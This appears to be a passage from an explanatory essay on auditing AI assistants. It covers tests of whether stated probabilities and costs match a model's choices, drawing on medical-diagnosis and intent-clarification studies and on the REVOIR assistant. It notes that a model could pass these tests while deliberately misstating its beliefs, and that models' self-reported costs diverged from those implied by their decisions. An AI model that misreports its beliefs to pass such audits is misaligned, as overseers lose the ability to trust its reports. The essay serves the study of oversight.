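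The tests allow for imperfect agents, as long as they maximize expected utility minus a penalty that depends on their choice probabilities. Such agents include softmax choosers and those that stay close to a default policy. The tests also allow any utilities that depend only on the action and the true state.

This condition rules out utilities that depend on the evidence x, such as the utility W of an assistant whose goal changes with the user's words. Without it, any decisions would count as rational, because an observer could assign a utility of 1 to whatever the model does on seeing x and 0 to everything else. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that an observer can't use behavior to distinguish beliefs about the patient's condition from preferences that vary with the condition because they depend on the evidence. They therefore choose to count whatever predicts the condition as belief.

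Given this condition, they prove that a model passes both tests exactly when some agent of this kind that really believed the stated probabilities could produce the same data. They describe a pass as "closer to failing to falsify the belief report" than to proving it, and note that a sufficiently sophisticated model could pass while deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

With two possible states, a model wouldn't have to be very sophisticated to misstate its probabilities without changing the result of either test. The first test uses the stated probabilities only to group cases, and the second uses only their order, so the model could replace them with any others that preserve the order. For example, the assistant with a prior of 0.7 would do exactly as well on both tests if it stated 0.98 after a grumble and 0.73 after silence, which are the posteriors of the version with a prior of 0.95.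 The tests therefore still can't distinguish one prior from another when a difference in stakes offsets the difference in probability.

Other checks do depend on the size of the numbers. Yamin and colleagues also tested whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other. For instance, if a description leaves out a patient's age, the model's stated probability of disease should equal the average of its probabilities for each age group, weighted by how likely it considers each group. The models were typically much less consistent than a baseline fitted to the true probabilities.

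In the papers example, an assistant that stated 0.98 and 0.73, with a prior of 0.95 but only a 72 percent chance of a grumble, would fail this check. But an assistant that took all its stated numbers from the 0.95 version would pass.

### From stated beliefs to implied costs

An auditor who accepts a model's stated probabilities can combine them with its choices to estimate how bad the model considers each kind of mistake, which choices alone could not show. Yamin, Tang and colleagues did this in May 2026 in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* The probability at which a model switches from one choice to another gives the relative weight of the two mistakes. If it switches from ruling out a disease to diagnosing it at a stated probability of 0.2, it must weigh missing the disease four times as heavily as a false alarm. The researchers used the same four tasks and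 model settings, assumed softmax choices, and estimated the weights of a missed disease and a deferral relative to that of a false alarm.

Any error in the stated beliefs carries over to these estimates. If the model in this example really acts on a probability of 0.1 whenever it states 0.2, its loss from a missed disease is nine times its loss from a false alarm. Yamin and colleagues found that random noise that changed the beliefs by about 10 percent changed the estimated ratios by at most 2.5 percent. But random errors largely cancel out, unlike a consistent overstatement. If a papers assistant stated the beliefs of the 0.95 version, this method would yield that version's very large losses under θ2.

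The researchers also asked the models for the costs directly. The table shows how often each model's decision was the best one given its stated probability and either set of costs.

| Model | Costs the model gave for the task in general | Costs estimated from its decisions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 73% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% |

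The estimated costs had an advantage because the researchers had fitted them to the decisions in question. The prompt also asked what the relative costs "should be", so a model could have given a sensible answer about medicine that didn't describe its own decisions. Either way, an auditor can't treat the answer as a report of the costs the model acts on. Asking about a particular patient instead of the task in general didn't reliably help.

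Stated preferences have proved unreliable outside medicine as well. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) gave language models 15 standard tests of preferences and had them play three games in which self-interest conflicts with the common good. Preferences inferred from the tests did not consistently predict play. Models of behavior fitted to one game had some predictive value in the others, and they predicted better when Abels and colleagues estimated preferences and decision errors together. For an auditor, predicting a model's choices in a new setting is a better check than asking it to describe its preferences.

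### Supplying a probability can change more than the belief

The May study also tested an assumption behind one method of identifying a prior, that a model's utilities stay the same when a tester states a probability in the prompt. Yamin and colleagues gave the models the true probability that each patient was ill, and predicted how much this would reduce the losses from bad decisions if it changed only the models' beliefs and not their implied utilities.

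The predictions failed, with a correlation of −0.26 between predicted and actual improvement across models, tasks and ways of scoring the losses. When the researchers also let the costs change to those implied by the new decisions, the correlation rose to 0.75. Some of this rise was to be expected, because the new costs were inferred from the same decisions whose effects they were used to predict. But the negative correlation is hard to reconcile with fixed costs. The models deferred less when the prompt included a probability, as if deferring had become more costly relative to a wrong diagnosis.

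Such a shift could mislead an auditor of the papers assistant. Suppose that seeing any statistic makes the version with a prior of 0.7 treat the gain from rightly discarding and the loss from wrongly discarding as equal. It would then be indifferent between discarding and leaving when the stated statistic is 50 percent instead of 60. The auditor would report a prior of 0.61, the same error as with a copy that averages the statistic with its own prior. If the statistic only made asking less attractive, it wouldn't affect the comparison between discarding and leaving, so an auditor should prefer comparisons that don't involve asking.

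Another version of the experiment gave each model the probability it had stated in a separate conversation. The implied costs changed substantially, and the decisions fitted the model's beliefs and implied costs much better. The share that fitted rose from 75 to 100 percent for GPT-5 with high reasoning and from 73 to 95 percent for DeepSeek R1. Repeating the number should have made little difference if it had already been guiding the decisions, so the models were evidently able to use it but had not been using it fully.

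Stating the costs in a prompt doesn't justify treating them as known instead of estimating them. When the researchers put a set of costs in the prompt, the implied costs usually moved in the right direction, but some stopped short, others overshot, and a minority moved the wrong way.

### When the unknown is a goal

The first test needs a record of the user's goal that the assistant's decision can't affect. A user's goal is harder to record than whether a patient had heart disease, which a medical record can show.

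People whose papers have been discarded may say they never needed them, a problem that also affects bets on what a user wants. Suppose an assistant honestly states a 0.7 probability that each user wants their papers discarded, then tosses a coin to decide whether to discard them. If a third of the users who wanted their papers kept change their story after losing them, 80 percent of the users whose papers are gone will report having wanted that, compared with 70 percent of the others. The assistant then fails the test, although it knew nothing beyond what it stated.

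An auditor can check a model's stated uncertainty against a known answer by fixing that answer before the test. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) describes training and testing assistants on requests from which researchers have removed information. For example, "Throw away the papers on my desk" could become "Deal with the papers on my desk", and the right answer would be to throw them away. This method works only for wishes that somebody has already put into words. It may also misrepresent users who leave a detail out themselves, because they may care less about it than people who include it. A stated probability could therefore be right for one group and wrong for the other.

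The puzzle that Poelitz and colleagues studied is a cleaner case because every instruction had a right answer. The probabilities the models stated differed from their accuracy by about 0.15 on average. The probabilities with which the models produced their chosen actions were much less well calibrated, averaging 0.97 although only 53 percent of the choices were right. An auditor who treated these output probabilities as beliefs about the person's intentions would greatly overestimate how certain the models were.

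The models' stated beliefs also became more spread out when the instructions were vague, but they were too spread out when the instructions were clear. With the most detailed instructions, the models made no errors, yet their average uncertainty was about that of an even split among four pieces. With the vaguest instructions, their average uncertainty was about that of an even split among 16 pieces, and they chose the wrong piece 77 percent of the time. The records include a stated distribution, a choice and the intended piece, which the first test requires.

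Poelitz and colleagues tested whether such statements help people in a study with 210 participants. People who saw only the model's usual message accepted 78 percent of its wrong placements. That rate fell to 36 percent when the message described the piece and expressed doubt on turns that the researchers knew were wrong. Doubt based on the model's own stated uncertainty came at the wrong times too often to be useful, and could do more harm than good.

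The case for banning utilities that depend on the evidence is also weaker when the uncertainty is about goals. An abnormal heart trace makes disease more likely but does little to change how bad it would be to miss the disease. A user's message can be both evidence and an instruction. "Please be careful with my desk" may make it more likely that the user wants the papers there kept, make losing them worse, and serve as an instruction. An assistant whose only aim is to follow instructions naturally has utilities that depend on the message. Under the ban, its obedience would count in the tests as belief about the user's goal.

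The starting prior is as hard to audit with these tests as with a probe, because it doesn't vary from case to case. An auditor can instead work backward from the posteriors. Suppose the assistant states a probability of 0.875 that a user who grumbles wants the papers gone, and states that users who want them gone are three times as likely to grumble as the others. Its posterior odds are 7 to 1, so its prior odds are 7 to 3, which is a probability of 0.7. Its answer after silence should lead to the same prior, and if it doesn't, the assistant has no single stated prior to audit.

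### Assistants that list the possible intents

Some researchers build assistants that record their own uncertainty, such as REVOIR (Nguyen-Hien and colleagues) and a similar assistant described in *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026). Both place a language model inside an ordinary program that decides whether to ask or act. The table compares Dong and colleagues' assistant with REVOIR as set up for ambiguous questions.

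| Part of the decision | REVOIR | Dong and colleagues' assistant |
|---|---|---|
| List of intents | The language model proposes five | The task supplies a set, such as 100 animals |
| Probabilities | The language model scores each intent's fit with the conversation from 0 to 10, and the program rescales the scores to add up to 1 | The language model states them |
| Effect of an answer | The language model scores the intents again | The language model states new probabilities |
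| Value of acting | The language model scores the proposed answer against each intent | The researchers set it, for example 10 for a correct diagnosis |
| Cost of asking | The user sets limits on words read and written | The researchers set a cost per question |
| Choice to ask or act | The program picks the higher value | The program picks the higher value |

An auditor of REVOIR can read the five intents, their weights, the word limits and the calculated values of asking and acting. They can also change a weight and recalculate the choice. If REVOIR asks about the papers, the auditor can tell from the calculation whether the question came from uncertainty or from a general tendency to ask.

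But the weights come only from the network's scores, so the prior depends entirely on which intents the network proposes and how it scores them. The way the list divides the intents can change what the assistant does. Suppose the network proposes one intent that involves throwing the papers away and four that involve keeping them (file, scan, stack or leave them), and gives each a score of 5. Throwing them away then has a weight of 0.2. If the network had proposed only "throw away" and "keep", with equal scores, that weight would be 0.5. With the original payoffs, the assistant would leave the papers in the first case and ask in the second.

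The designers also chose how to convert scores to probabilities. Scores of 8 and 4 become weights of 0.67 and 0.33. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues say the score serves as a log-likelihood, and if the program exponentiated it, as is normal for a log-likelihood, the first weight would be 0.98. The papers assistant asks when the weight is 0.67 and discards when it is 0.98. Nothing in the network determines which of the two weights is its belief.

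Dong and colleagues' assistant has fewer hidden parts, since the researchers set the utilities. Its updates still depend on the network, which doesn't have to follow Bayes' rule. To value a question, the program gets new probabilities from the network for each possible answer and calculates how much better the assistant could then act. Suppose the current probability of θ1 is 0.7 and the question is useless, with "yes" and "no" equally likely whatever the user wants. The probability should stay at 0.7 after either answer. If the network instead raises it to 0.9 after "yes" and leaves it at 0.7 after "no", the best available action is worth 3 after "yes" and 1 after "no", an average of 2. Discarding the papers without asking is worth 1, so the program would value the useless question at 1 and might ask it. An auditor could catch this by checking that the new probabilities for the possible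 answers average to the current one, a kind of consistency that was often missing in the medical tasks.

These assistants perform well. In a simulated household with hidden user preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the preferences when it had examples of other users. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. Dong and colleagues' assistant matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. However, REVOIR's users were all simulated, and good results show only that the weights are useful for choosing, not that they are accurate.

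The program also doesn't control everything the assistant does. In REVOIR's question-answering version, the network receives the list of intents and weights and then writes a single answer, which might not depend on them. The weights determine whether REVOIR asks, but how much they affect its answer still has to be tested.

### Claims that an audit can test

The claims below differ in how much an auditor must assume before a test can provide evidence against them. A model's choices alone can never be enough to test the claim that it has a specific prior over human goals, however many choices the auditor collects.

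| Claim | What the auditor has to assume | A result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant asks more readily when tasks are complex | The measure of complexity is sound, and longer tasks don't explain the difference | It asks equally often per step on simple and complex tasks |
| It asks when it would otherwise mistake the goal | Somebody recorded the goal before the assistant acted | Copies that carry on without asking do as well at those points as elsewhere |
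| Its stated probabilities match what users want | The test users resemble the real ones | It states 0.7 in cases where half the users want the papers gone |
| Its stated probability contains all it knows about the goal | Rounding and random variation are small, and its decisions vary | Among cases with the same stated probability, its decisions still predict the goal |
| Its stated probability guides its choices | Utilities don't depend on the user's message, and restating a number doesn't change them | Choices don't move with the number, or they change when the tester repeats the number back |
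| It acts as if its prior were 0.7 | The list of goals, the payoffs, the likelihoods and the decision rule are right | Its choices at new stakes or after new remarks don't fit 0.7 |
| An internal state represents the probability of a goal and drives its choices | The edit changes that state and little else | Editing the state leaves its choices unchanged |
| An explicit list of intents determines whether it asks | The auditor can see and rerun the whole program | Changing the weights doesn't change the choice as the formula predicts |
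| Its prior is 0.7, and not 0.95 with larger stakes | Utilities are comparable across goals, or one belief drives both its choices and its predictions about users | A bet in the common unit, or its predictions of users' remarks, imply a different prior |
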